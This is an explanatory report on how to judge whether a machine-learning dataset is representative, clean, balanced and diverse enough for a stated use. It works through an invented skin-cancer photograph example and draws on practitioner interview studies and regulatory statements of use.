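# Judging whether a machine learning dataset is representative, clean, balanced and diverse enough for its use

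## What the four qualities mean and why they depend on use

In machine learning, an algorithm builds a computer program from many examples instead of a person writing out the rules. The examples are called a dataset, and the program is called a model. People who build datasets commonly call one good when it is representative of the cases the model will be used on, its labels are clean, its classes are balanced, and the people and conditions in it are diverse. Improving one of these qualities can worsen another. How much of each a dataset needs depends on who will use the model, on whom, and for what decision.

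In an invented example, a family-doctor service wants a model that estimates from a photograph whether a skin lesion is cancer. About 2% of the lesions its doctors photograph will be cancer. Of its patients, 80% are in skin-tone group A, 15% in B and 5% in C. The only available photographs come from the archive of a specialist hospital, which sees lesions that have already worried somebody. Of the archive's 10,000 photographs, 20% show cancer. Group A accounts for 92% of the photographs, B for 7% and C for 1%. Within both the service and the archive, the cancer rate is the same for every group, so the archive contains 1,840 cancers from group A, 140 from B and 20 from C.

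### Basic terms

Each example in the archive pairs a photograph with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. The label is either "cancer" or "benign", and each possible answer is a class. The builders split the examples into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back to test the model on new photographs. A subgroup is a part of the population that shares a trait, such as age, skin tone, region or make of camera. A distribution is how examples are spread across the possible values of something. For example, the archive's distribution over skin-tone groups is 92%, 7% and 1%. Prevalence is the share of cases in a population that belong to the class of interest, so the prevalence of cancer is 20% in the archive and 2% at the service.

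The simplest score for a model is accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, but it misleads badly when one class is rare. A program that answered "benign" to every photograph would be right 98% of the time at the family-doctor service but would never find a cancer. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) warns that accuracy can rank such a trivial program above a model that has learnt something. Medical work therefore relies on other measures. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the model flags. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged lesions that are cancer.

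Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both places. Among 10,000 archive photographs, it flags 1,800 of the 2,000 cancers and 800 of the 8,000 benign lesions, which gives a positive predictive value of 69%. Among 10,000 photographs from the family doctors, it flags 180 of the 200 cancers and 980 of the 9,800 benign lesions. The positive predictive value drops to just under 16% only because cancer is less prevalent in these photographs.

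### The four qualities

Representativeness is how well a dataset stands for the target population, meaning the people, cases and conditions that the model will meet in use. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, found that the word "lacks a single precise meaning" and that its senses range from a proportionate match to coverage and inclusiveness. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, turned this ambiguity into measurable concepts, of which reflection and coverage matter here. Reflection means that the dataset has the same proportions as the target population. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses this sense when it calls a sample representative if it contains key characteristics in similar proportion to the population. Coverage means that the dataset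 has enough examples of every group or condition that matters, whatever its share.

Reflection and coverage pull apart as soon as a group is small. A sample of 1,000 photographs that reflects the family-doctor service has 50 from group C, and at 2% prevalence only one of those 50 shows cancer. Taking equal numbers from A, B and C would cover group C much better and would no longer reflect the patients. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest Shannon entropy as one measure of coverage across categories:

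$$C = -\sum_{i} s_i \log s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the dataset in category $i$. The value is highest when all the shares are equal. With natural logarithms, the archive's skin-tone groups score 0.31, a perfect reflection of the service's patients scores 0.61, and equal thirds score 1.10. So the dataset with the best coverage on this measure is a poor reflection. Entropy also ignores size: thirty photographs in equal thirds score the same as thirty thousand, and a builder still has to count how many each group has.

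One dataset can sometimes satisfy both readings. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a study of suicide attempts that used a survey of American adults. The survey deliberately included extra Black, Hispanic and young adult respondents, and the researchers then weighted the answers to match the national population. This method, called reweighting, counts some examples more than others so that the dataset's proportions match a target.

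Label cleanliness is how correct and consistent the labels are for the dataset's purpose. Wrong labels are called label noise, whether the errors are random or follow a pattern. The purpose matters because a label can be accurate about something other than what the model needs to learn. If the archive's labels recorded what the referring doctor suspected rather than what the laboratory found, they could record those suspicions accurately and still teach a model the wrong thing about cancer. Labels can also be inconsistent. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two radiologists who mark out the same image differently because their opinions differ or their hands shake.

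Class balance is how close the classes are to having equal numbers of examples. The archive has one cancer for every four benign lesions, while the service will see one for every 49. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2024) reports that most research on class imbalance deals with ratios between 1:4 and 1:100. The archive is at the mild end of that range, and the service is well inside it.

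Population diversity is the range of people, places and conditions that a dataset contains. Unlike coverage, it is not measured against a target. Photographs from thirty countries make a dataset diverse even if the model will be used only on patients in one town, photographed with a camera that is not represented in the dataset.

A dataset can have any one of the four qualities without the other three. For example, suppose a small clinic owns one camera, all its patients belong to group A, and one in ten of their lesions is cancer. The table describes four sets of ten photographs that someone might offer the clinic. In any set with two wrong labels, one cancer is labeled "benign" and one benign lesion is labeled "cancer", so the errors don't change the class counts.

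| Set | Skin-tone groups | Cameras | Cancer / benign | Wrong labels | The only quality present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 from A | the clinic's own | 1 / 9 | 2 | Representativeness (reflection) |
| 2 | 10 from B | one other model | 1 / 9 | 0 | Label cleanliness |
| 3 | 10 from B | one other model | 5 / 5 | 2 | Class balance |
| 4 | 5 from B, 5 from C | five other models | 1 / 9 | 2 | Population diversity |

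Ten photographs are far too few to train on, but the same combinations can occur in a dataset of any size. If the clinic gives set 1 to the family-doctor service, whose patients include three skin-tone groups, the set is no longer representative, even though its photographs haven't changed.

### Fitness for use

The view that data is good or bad only relative to a stated purpose is called fitness for use. The idea comes from the literature on product quality, and Wang and Strong (1996) applied it to data in *Beyond accuracy*. They thought firms focused too narrowly on accuracy, and they asked "data consumers", the people who use data in their work, what quality meant to them.

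They began by asking 25 people in industry and 112 business students with work experience to list whatever attributes came to mind, and collected 179. They then posted a questionnaire to 1,500 graduates of an American business programme, who rated 118 attributes on a scale from 1 (extremely important) to 9 (not important). From 355 usable replies, factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items with similar patterns of ratings, produced 20 dimensions. Eighteen people sorted these into piles, after which Wang and Strong dropped five. Twelve more people sorted the remaining fifteen into four categories, and 81% of their placements agreed with the grouping that Wang and Strong had in mind:

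- Intrinsic quality: accuracy, objectivity, believability and reputation.
- Contextual quality: relevancy, timeliness, completeness, added value and an appropriate amount of data.
- Representational quality: interpretability, ease of understanding, and consistent and concise presentation. Despite its name, this category concerns format and meaning and has nothing to do with representativeness.
- Accessibility: ease of access, and security of access.

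The contextual category contains the qualities that nobody can judge without knowing the task. Managers at one investment firm believed that their databases were perfect, meaning accurate. When they went through the framework with the people who used the data, they found that some figures arrived too late for some tasks and that the files did not include the currency of the amounts.

Of the four qualities that dataset builders now ask for, only label cleanliness clearly fits Wang and Strong's 1996 list, under accuracy. Population diversity was nearly included as "variety of data and data sources", but they cut that dimension because it ranked 16th of 20 in their survey and the sorters could not agree on where it belonged. Representativeness is at most implicit in completeness, which covered the breadth, depth and scope of the information. Class balance is missing, and Schwabe and colleagues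 also found no match for it when they compared the 1996 list with their own dimensions for medical training data.

The most likely explanation is the kind of work the respondents did. A manager who looks up a customer's debt needs that one record to be right, however many other customers are in debt. A learning algorithm uses all the records together, so their proportions affect what it learns. Schwabe and colleagues noticed the same gap in medicine, where quality frameworks for health records often focus on the individual patient and omit representativeness, which becomes crucial when someone reuses the records to train a model. Class balance matters for a more technical reason, since an algorithm needs enough examples of a class to learn its patterns.

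The fifteen dimensions deserve some caution because only 24% of the people who received the questionnaire sent back a usable reply, those who did were all graduates of a single programme, and Wang and Strong called their study exploratory. Their definition of data quality as fitness for use has lasted better than their list of dimensions. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (Papastergios, Ehrlinger and Gounaris, 2025) still uses it, though the user may now be an AI system as well as a person. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes, from the study of driving data, that the requirements have to come from the application because no universal notion of quality will work.

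People can still measure a dataset before they settle its purpose. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) sorts the measures in two international standards into those that a program can compute from the data alone, those that need parameters, and those that need expert knowledge. Counting classes needs only the data, so a script can calculate that 20% of the archive's labels are "cancer", but judging whether 20% is too many requires knowledge of the family-doctor service.

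### Why training and test sets can need different data

Developers use a training set to teach a model and a test set to predict how the model will do in use, so data that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

The usual advice is to make the test set resemble the data the model will meet in use. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) requires the test set, the population of interest and the real application to be consistent with one another. It also forbids using the test data in any step of model building, because builders won't have future cases when they build a model. The *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023) recommends matching the real distribution because a score from a test set with different proportions may be a poor guide to performance in production. For example, testing the skin-lesion model on the archive would suggest that 69% of its warnings were correct, but only about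 16% would be correct among the family doctors' patients.

The archive's excess of cancers is useful for training. If 10,000 photographs had the service's proportions, only 200 would show cancer, against the archive's 2,000. Schwabe and colleagues accept that deliberately overrepresenting rare classes may help an algorithm learn them. But a model trained on the archive may learn a cancer rate ten times the one the family doctors will see. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* therefore treats prevalence as two separate problems: builders must allow for the training set's prevalence when they fit the model, and for the target population's prevalence when the model makes predictions.

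Testing can call for coverage as well as reflection. A test set of 1,000 photographs in the service's proportions contains only one cancer from group C. The model either catches it or misses it, so its measured sensitivity for the group can only be 100% or 0%, and neither is a reliable estimate. Builders who want to know how well the model detects cancer in group C have to include more of the group's cancers than the service's proportions would give, report the group's result separately, and reweight the examples when calculating the overall figure.

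### How published frameworks divide the four

Other writers sort these ideas differently. Schwabe and colleagues include variety and class balance in representativeness and treat noisy labels as part of the measurement process. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) lists balance, diversity and representativeness as three separate characteristics. Reis and colleagues keep balance and diversity but leave out accuracy, reasoning that the choice of which driving scenes to record does not affect how accurate the recordings are.

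The same word can also have different meanings. Zhou and colleagues use "variety" to mean that a test set shares few examples with the training set, regardless of the range of people in either. Papastergios and colleagues found that in some software tools "completeness" refers to a count of the rows in a table, and in others to a check for empty cells.

The rest of this report treats the four qualities separately and does not count class balance or population diversity as part of representativeness. If the builders of the skin-lesion model added cancers to the archive until half the photographs showed one, class balance would improve but reflection would get worse. Treating both as representativeness would hide this tradeoff. Where the two readings of representativeness lead to different decisions, the report uses "reflection" or "coverage" instead.

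## How practitioners describe good data

Wang and Strong based their 1996 list of data quality dimensions on answers from people who used company databases. Since 2022, researchers have asked similar questions of people who build and use machine learning datasets. These practitioners agree that quality matters a great deal but disagree about what it is, and many describe working in ways that fall short of their own standards.

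### A top priority without a shared definition

For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) held half-hour interviews with ten people at Google who work on data for large language models. Four built tools, three developed models and three evaluated them. All ten brought up data quality as a challenge, and it was the top priority in every kind of work, but no definition of it had general support. One person who prepared training data said that colleagues often disagree about whether a dataset is good and have no objective standard for settling it. Another said that even a model's answers are hard to score, which makes it hard to tell whether a change to the data has helped.

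Without a standard, the practitioners mostly judged their data by looking at it. All ten opened it in spreadsheets and read a few examples. "I'll read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle," one explained. Most also wrote their own analysis code. The model developers rarely looked at training data unless the finished model surprised them, because they assumed the data team had already fixed everything.

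Reading ten examples will reveal a broken file, but ten are too few to show much about who is in the data. In the skin-lesion archive, where group C makes up 1%, a random sample of ten photographs would include nobody from group C about nine times out of ten.

The Google toolmakers thought there was no agreement because the field was too young, while the people who built and evaluated models thought it was because every project needed something different. But when Qian and colleagues asked what those needs were, the answers overlapped. Six people wanted a summary of a dataset's main features, four wanted checks for unsafe content and three wanted to see how long the texts were. They largely agreed on what to measure but had no rule for deciding which measurements were good enough. The sample was small, with ten people from one company, and the interviewers were their colleagues.

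*Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) draws on interviews with 18 makers of public datasets. For them, a good dataset reflects its target population and stays relevant to the project. It has no missing, inconsistent or duplicate entries, and its makers have removed blurry, nonsensical and inappropriate content. Orr and Crawford emailed 47 people behind datasets that were heavily cited or that companies had used for large models such as GPT-3, and interviewed the 18 who agreed between July and September 2022. Twelve of the 18 had worked at universities when they made their datasets, four at non-profits and two at companies.

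They had no common procedure for producing good data, and one complained that there were no real guidelines. Like the Google practitioners, they looked at examples by hand, but they recommended the practice. Manual inspection of WorldStrat, a collection of satellite images, revealed black bars across some pictures, which its makers traced to a mismatch between two coordinate systems. Inspection is good for finding faults like this one, which nobody would have written a test for in advance, but it gives poor estimates of how common anything is, so a builder also needs counts.

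The creators also wanted people to build datasets for a particular purpose instead of adapting whatever they could find, but all of them had seen others use their work in unexpected ways. For example, researchers who study the emotional tone of text used a set of product reviews that was meant for recommendation systems. A creator can judge whether a dataset suits its original purpose, but anyone who reuses it has to check that it suits theirs. Orr and Crawford's sample leans towards academics with well-known datasets and leaves out the workers who label the examples.

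### Diversity and what it costs

One of those 18 creators had worked on the IKEA Assembly dataset, a set of videos of people putting furniture together. Researchers can use it to develop programs that recognise actions and body postures. The team filmed in five environments, with different furniture and actors in each, so that the action could not be inferred from the background. If each action were filmed in its own room, a model could learn to recognise the room instead of the action. The room would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but not when the model is used.

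Varying the actors was harder than varying the rooms. Most were students in their early twenties from the team's own computer science department, and only a quarter were women. The team had trouble recruiting more women and lacked the money to keep trying. It then ran an off-the-shelf pose estimator, a program that estimates a person's body position from an image, and found that it did worse on the women than on the men. This worried the team because others might use the videos to develop robotic arms for factory floors. The team suspected that clothing, including the headscarves Iranian participants wore, caused the gap, and thought the pose estimator's training data might have lacked such variety.

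An off-the-shelf program has already learnt from other people's data, so the small share of women in the IKEA videos did not cause its poorer results, although Orr and Crawford describe them as a consequence of the unbalanced dataset. The shortage of women does make the measured error rate for women less certain, and a model trained on these videos would have fewer examples of women to learn from. It also raises the overall score of a program that does worse on women. If a program were right 90% of the time on men and 70% on women, it would score 85% on a test set with one quarter women and 80% on one with equal numbers.

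For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people between November 2023 and March 2024. Each had made at least one dataset of images, text or both that was meant to be fair. The participants defined "fair" themselves, and their definitions covered who and what the dataset contains, how its makers treat the people who supply and label the data, and how openly they release it.

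Improving one kind of diversity can limit another when builders need enough examples of every combination. One curator said that nobody can have complete diversity of race, geography, time of day and everything else: "Once you clamp on one, the other one goes away." If builders wanted cancers from each skin-tone group in five age bands and photographed with four makes of camera, the archive's 20 cancers from group C would have to cover 20 combinations, leaving one photograph for each. Money spent on filling one gap could not then be spent on another. Taken literally, though, the curator's statement is too strong, because a single photograph of an elderly patient from group C, taken with an unusual camera, adds to three kinds of diversity at once.

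Some gaps are also hard or expensive to fill. The same curator found plenty of web images from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find any from African and Middle Eastern countries. A curator of medical data offered experts $75 or $100 an hour to label radiology images and still had trouble recruiting them. Another curator described arguing with clients who asked why they should care about the last 1% of their customers when the other 99% would be fine.

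Some curators in Zhao and colleagues' study also distrusted standard cleaning methods, such as filters that remove dialect and majority voting among labellers, because these can erase minority views and voices. The curators had chosen to work on fairness and were mostly in North America and Europe, so their concerns may not be typical of dataset builders.

### What a larger group works on

Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, surveyed people who work on machine learning products in the European Union. They began recruiting in November 2024, through online communities and professional contacts who passed the questionnaire on. Of the 250 people who started it, 185 in 24 countries completed it. Respondents ticked the data-quality work they do, the problems they face and their reasons for dealing with those problems. The table shows the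 most common activities and problems, and the leading reason.

| Answer | Share of respondents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Activity: filling in missing values | 66% | 59–72% |
| Activity: matching the data's attributes to the project's goals | 54% | 47–61% |
| Activity: checking accuracy and reliability | 50% | 43–57% |
| Problem: missing critical values | 43% | 36–50% |
| Problem: lack of documentation | 41% | 34–48% |
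| Problem: privacy | 37% | 30–44% |
| Problem: incorrect values | 33% | 27–40% |
| Problem: biased data | 30% | 24–37% |
| Reason: effect on the model's performance | 68% | 61–74% |

Wang and colleagues treat the top three activities as priorities, but a tick shows only that somebody does a task. Filling in missing values may rank first because every project has some, regardless of how important people think they are. Filling them in also makes a dataset complete only in a narrow sense. The skin-lesion archive could have every field filled in and still include almost nobody from group C.

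The answers also depend on which options the survey offered. Wang and colleagues built the questionnaire around nine dimensions that appear in both the technical literature and EU law. Class balance is not one of them, representation is included under bias, and label errors have no separate dimension. The survey therefore cannot show how much respondents care about balanced classes or clean labels.

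When asked what they attend to at each stage of a project, respondents mentioned relevance 86 times for dataset design and collection, but fairness only 23 times. They mentioned fairness 34 times for data processing and 30 times for model evaluation. By those later stages, changing who is in the data usually means going back to collect more, so Wang and colleagues recommend moving bias checks into dataset design.

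Respondents who worked on fair representation were more likely to report biased data as a problem (the correlation was 0.58, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Wang and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the work fails, since teams probably take it up where bias is already severe or visible. A team that never compares groups may also have biased data without knowing it. The sample is also skewed, because recruitment spread through personal networks and 29.5% of respondents worked in organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

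### Quality as support for a claim

Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) concluded in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* that practitioners judge data by whether it can support a specific claim about an AI system. They interviewed 16 practitioners in nine organisations between April and June 2026, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Nine of the practitioners worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, three on telecoms, one on industrial automation, and the other three on data services, general-purpose models or AI for several industries.

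This is a stricter version of fitness for use, because a single use can involve several claims. Suppose the family-doctor service bought a finished model and tested it on the whole archive, and the model found 90% of the cancers in each skin-tone group. In group A, that would be 1,656 of 1,840 cancers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 91%. In group C, it would be 18 of 20, with an interval of about 70% to 97%. The archive would therefore support a much less precise claim about the hospital's patients in group C than about those in group A. Neither result would show how many of the model's warnings would be correct at the service, where cancer is ten times rarer.

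The practitioners judged representativeness by asking whether the data covers the situations in which the system must behave safely, including rare ones and ones that the equipment cannot record, such as crashes that destroy a car's data recorder. A dataset with the same proportions as everyday driving could lack this coverage. One participant set different standards for training data and validation data (the data that developers use to check a model).

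The participants disagreed about synthetic data, which is generated by a program. One trusted synthetic depth measurements more than real outdoor ones, because the real ones were unreliable. Another used artificial scenarios to cover events too rare to observe. A third warned that examples generated from a few real ones stay close to them and reveal little about the boundary between classes. All three can be right, because the value of synthetic data depends on what the program is built from. A simulator that encodes reliable knowledge of geometry can add information about depth, but a program given only the archive's 20 cancers from group C would mostly produce variations on those 20.

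"Fitness for a specific claim" is Gopinath and colleagues' interpretation, not a phrase the 16 participants agreed on. One researcher coded all the transcripts, and the sample is weighted towards automotive work. Gopinath and colleagues say the wider framework they built on the idea needs testing in other organisations and fields.

### How the answers differ by field

People who work on driving systems talk mostly about road conditions and sensors. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes between October 2024 and April 2025 for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. They sorted the experts' complaints into 18 recurring kinds of error. One is that datasets contain too much clear weather, so models perform poorly in rain or at night. Another is that the guidelines leave out unusual cases,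 so labellers have to guess whether a pedestrian on a scooter counts. A third is that labellers don't know what the labels are for, which makes it hard for them to choose the most useful label.

In medicine, Ng, Youssef and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people who create health datasets or use them for machine learning for *Perceptions of Data Set Experts on Important Characteristics of Health Data Sets*. Like Wang and Strong's respondents, they considered both the data and its context, but they also asked whether its makers had acquired it ethically and how it would affect society. Medical labels depend on scarce professional judgement. For *Zones of (un)certainty*, researchers interviewed 12 people at two Dutch academic medical centres between March and June 2025, including junior doctors who label scans, health records and heart signals. Developers treat these doctors' decisions as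 the correct answers, or "ground truth".

The Google interviews show little agreement about what makes text good for language models. But one of Gopinath and colleagues' participants, who worked on general-purpose models, was on a team that accepted only lawful content with a permissive licence or an explicit contract, no matter how useful other material might be. The same participant did not regard AI-generated text as authentic data and feared that models would learn from their own output. The automotive participants, by contrast, put representativeness and sensor calibration ahead of data-protection law.

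**Finance.** In banks and audit firms, good data is data whose history a team can explain to an inspector. The group behind the European survey also interviewed 14 practitioners for about an hour each between April and December 2025 (Wang, Groth and colleagues, 2026, *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*). Five of the 14 worked at least partly in finance and four in audit. Most said that audits, legal duties or fear of fines drove their work on data quality. One data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page report that explained the team's technical work in plain language.

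Some of these differences probably come from how the studies were done. Wang, Groth and colleagues heard about audits, which is unsurprising because they chose people with experience of legal compliance and asked them about legal scenarios. Saeeda and colleagues heard about labellers after asking about labelling errors. The European survey gives a fairer comparison because everyone answered the same questions, though these covered only the handling of personal data. Respondents in healthcare dealt with 4.5 aspects of it on average, compared with 2.4 in technology and 1.8 in manufacturing.

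### Agreements and contradictions

Practitioners across these fields agree that they have to judge data against a purpose, and that the people closest to the data often lack the information to do so. In Saeeda and colleagues' study, labellers did not always know what the labels were for. A participant in Wang, Groth and colleagues' interviews said that upstream teams "don't always know what actually matters for the model."

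Practitioners rarely mentioned class balance, meaning equal numbers of examples in each class. When they spoke of balance, they usually meant an even spread of people, regions or weather. They may regard class balance as a matter for whoever trains the model, or interviewers who asked about fairness, law or labelling may have given them little reason to bring it up.

The sharpest disagreement is within medicine, over whether groups should appear in equal numbers. Experts interviewed for *Improving AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems and Their Integration Into Care* wanted equally weighted datasets with enough women and members of minorities. One called this a craft that people simply have to carry out. The curator who had struggled to hire radiology experts doubted the aim, because a model eventually has to work in an imbalanced world.

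The experts and the curator each have a point, because they wanted different things. The experts wanted the data to cover every kind of case, while the curator wanted it to reflect how often each kind occurs. The family-doctor service would need the latter to predict how many patients it will refer to a specialist each month. The two aims conflict only if one dataset has to serve both without reweighting. The claim that diversity is only a matter of skill is harder to defend, because the IKEA team knew what it wanted but could not afford it.

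Practitioners also disagree about size. One curator in Zhao and colleagues' study preferred small datasets for specific applications, because no single model would work across a region as varied as South Asia. Another doubted that anyone would train on a fair dataset unless it was very large. Both may be right about their own area, since someone building a model for one clinic can use far less data than someone building a general-purpose model.

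Practitioners disagree more deeply about measurement. The IKEA creator advised others to divide their data in several ways and report the distribution honestly. One of Zhao and colleagues' curators rejected the assumption that fairness can be measured at all. People can count how many members of each group are in a dataset without settling that dispute, but they have to settle it to decide whether the count is fair.

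Cleaning can also cause problems. A creator of WinoGrande, a set of language puzzles, told Orr and Crawford that a filter meant to keep hard examples also tended to keep faulty ones.

### Stated priorities and reported practice

What practitioners say they value often differs from what they report doing. For *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) interviewed 42 practitioners about problems they had met, and left six of the interviews out of the analysis. The most common data problem was incomplete data, which 16 people had faced, followed by inaccurate data, unrepresentative data and inaccurate labels. Unrepresentative data ranked third largely because the world had changed after the developers collected their data, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, rather than because groups of people were missing. The study had a category for unintended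 bias in the data, but no reported problem fell into it.

In the European survey, 30% of respondents reported biased data. The method probably explains part of the gap, since people tick a problem on a list more readily than they mention it unprompted. Missing values are also easy to notice because they often cause an error. A model can do badly on a small group for years without anyone noticing, unless someone calculates that group's results separately.

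Even teams that notice problems in their data may not fix them. Wang, Groth and colleagues gave their participants hypothetical scenarios and asked what their teams would realistically do. Several said that a good average score can hide a sharp drop for one group, and that fixing the drop takes new data, redesigned features or special tests. One engineer wanted to make such fixes, but the business wanted the model live, so it became "a negotiation rather than a quality decision." Some participants would refuse a promising dataset whose origins were unclear, but one admitted that the team might try it anyway to see whether it helped. Another recorded the origins of data only after something had gone wrong.

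These are participants' own accounts, which the researchers could not check against the companies' systems. Actual practice may be worse than participants described if they wanted to look careful.

Money and deadlines explain much of the gap, but participants in Wang, Groth and colleagues' interviews also described a problem that takes little money or time to fix: their teams rarely had clear criteria for when a model was good enough for a particular group. Improving the results for one group could lower overall accuracy, and without an agreed minimum, nobody could say whether the improvement was worth the loss. If the family-doctor service decided before training that the model must find at least 85% of cancers in every skin-tone group, a model that found 70% in group C would fail, whatever its average.

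## Stating the users, the people affected and the conditions of use

Before the family-doctor service can require a model to find 85% of cancers in every skin-tone group, it has to settle whose lesions the model will be used on and what a doctor will do with the result. A statement of use is a short document that settles these points before anyone collects or buys data. It describes who will operate the model, whose cases it will be used on, where and with what equipment, what decision will follow, the consequences of each kind of error, and how long the builders expect these conditions to hold.

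### What goes into the statement

Makers of medical devices already write similar statements. In January 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised DermaSensor, a device that takes optical measurements of a skin lesion and analyses them with machine learning. Innolitics' *DEN230008* (2024) reproduces the official wording, which limits the device to helping physicians who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer patients aged 40 and over to a dermatologist. Under this wording, the physician must already find the lesion suspicious, and must not use the device for screening or rely on it alone.

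A builder can check data against those limits. Lesions from thirty-year-olds don't belong in the test set, and neither do lesions that only a dermatologist would have picked out. But the wording leaves out how much harm errors would do, the expected prevalence and a review date, and builders need all three to decide how many examples of each kind to include.

*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes a longer document called a data requirements specification. For every use, intended or not, its writers answer six questions: who makes the decision, whom it affects, and what, where, when and why. One person owns the document, which also records any conflicts between the people consulted. The paper separates requirements from design decisions. For example, if the requirement is "at least 139 cancers from group C", buying photographs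 from another hospital is a design decision because it is one of several ways to meet that requirement.

The figure of 139 depends on how precisely the service wants to measure the model's sensitivity. Suppose that the true sensitivity is about 90% and that the service wants a 95% confidence interval of five percentage points either way. The number of cancers that the test set needs is then

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138.3$$

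which rounds up to 139. If the service bought a finished model and tested it on the whole archive, group A's 1,840 cancers would pass easily, group B's 140 would just pass, and group C's 20 would fail. Hutchinson and colleagues want data tests to give a yes or no like this, and they suspect an unclear requirement when a test can't. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) allows more room by setting a worst value, a threshold and a target. The service could accept 139 cancers per group, for example, while aiming for 300.

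Builders who already own a dataset may be tempted to write requirements that it already meets. Hutchinson and colleagues list this as a common difficulty, along with starting to collect data before finishing the analysis. The service can guard against this temptation by writing its statement before anyone counts what is in the archive.

### Users and the people affected

Doctors use the skin-lesion model, and the people it affects are mostly patients. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed a standard summary to accompany a model, with entries for intended users, intended uses and out-of-scope uses. A dataset builder also needs an entry for the people the model is used on, because the data has to represent them.

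The patients determine most of the requirements for representativeness and population diversity, including which skin tones, ages and parts of the body the photographs must show. They also determine the prevalence, which builders need to know before deciding how far to balance the classes. The doctors affect representativeness too, since they choose which lesions to photograph and how carefully. They also affect label cleanliness, because the labels have to match the question the doctor needs answered. Some people affected by the model will never appear in a photograph. For example, if family doctors refer too many harmless lesions, patients with cancer will wait longer to see a specialist.

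Results can change with the user even if the patients and the model stay the same. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues, 2026) combines 37 earlier reviews. In the studies that compared doctors with and without AI help, generalists' sensitivity rose from 64.6% to 92.5%, while expert dermatologists' rose only from 84.2% to 86.3%. The generalists also raised more false alarms, with specificity falling by about six percentage points. These studies were all experiments on selected images, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary clinics.

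The FDA's *Product Classification* database has an entry for skin-lesion software meant for physicians without training in skin cancer. The Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) covers a separate category for physicians who have that training. In that document, the FDA explains that choosing suitable lesions takes a trained clinician's expertise, and that the agency would need more data before extending the category to screening or triage.

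Users and patients can help write the statement. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) recommends a committee that includes representatives of the target population. In *Is a Seat at the Table Enough?* (2023), researchers asked teachers and students to specify a dataset for an educational model. The groups defined the use before they chose the labels, and the researchers reminded them that the labels would determine which questions the model could be used to answer.

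### One archive, two uses

The table gives the numbers for the running example, assuming that each group's share of the service's photographs matches its share of the patients.

| | 10,000 photographs from the family-doctor service | The hospital archive's 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 200 (2%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Benign | 9,800 (98%) | 8,000 (80%) |
| Group A | 8,000 (80%), with 160 cancers | 9,200 (92%), with 1,840 cancers |
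| Group B | 1,500 (15%), with 30 cancers | 700 (7%), with 140 cancers |
| Group C | 500 (5%), with 10 cancers | 100 (1%), with 20 cancers |

The archive underrepresents group C by a factor of five, yet it contains twice as many cancers from that group as the same number of photographs from the service would. Its bigger shortage is of benign lesions from group C. It has 80, while the service's photographs would include 490. Builders would therefore have trouble measuring how often the model raises false alarms in that group, as well as how often it misses cancers.

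Now suppose the hospital wants a model of its own, as a second reader. Its specialists would examine each lesion, record an opinion, and then see the model's opinion before deciding whether to take a biopsy, a tissue sample for the laboratory. The two statements of use might look like this:

| Item | Family-doctor service | Hospital's second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Family doctor without specialist training | Skin specialist who has already formed an opinion |
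| Cases | Any lesion the doctor photographs; 2% cancer | Any lesion the hospital photographs; 20% cancer |
| Skin-tone groups A, B and C | 80%, 15% and 5% | 92%, 7% and 1% |
| Place and equipment | Consulting rooms; doctors' phones | Hospital studio; the archive's camera |
| Decision | Whether to refer | Whether to take a biopsy |
| One missed cancer is as bad as | 99 unnecessary referrals | 19 unnecessary biopsies |
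| Review | After two years, or when phones or patients change | After two years, or when the camera or referrals change |

**Operator and cases.** The archive contains only lesions that had already worried somebody. The hospital's future patients will arrive in the same way, so the archive closely matches them in cancer rate and skin tone. Family doctors, however, will photograph lesions that nobody has sorted yet. The archive has too many cancers for their use. It also has the wrong benign lesions, because the moles that family doctors recognise as harmless never reached the hospital. Reweighting can reduce the cancers to 2% of the total but can't supply pictures of those moles. The FDA's order in the Federal Register addresses a similar problem by requiring manufacturers to test on lesions that representative users have selected, and to justify their choice of "mimic" lesions, which are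 benign but look like cancer.

**Equipment.** The hospital's second reader will receive pictures from the same camera that took the pictures in the archive. Pictures from the family doctors' phones will differ in colour, lighting and blur, and the archive has no phone pictures.

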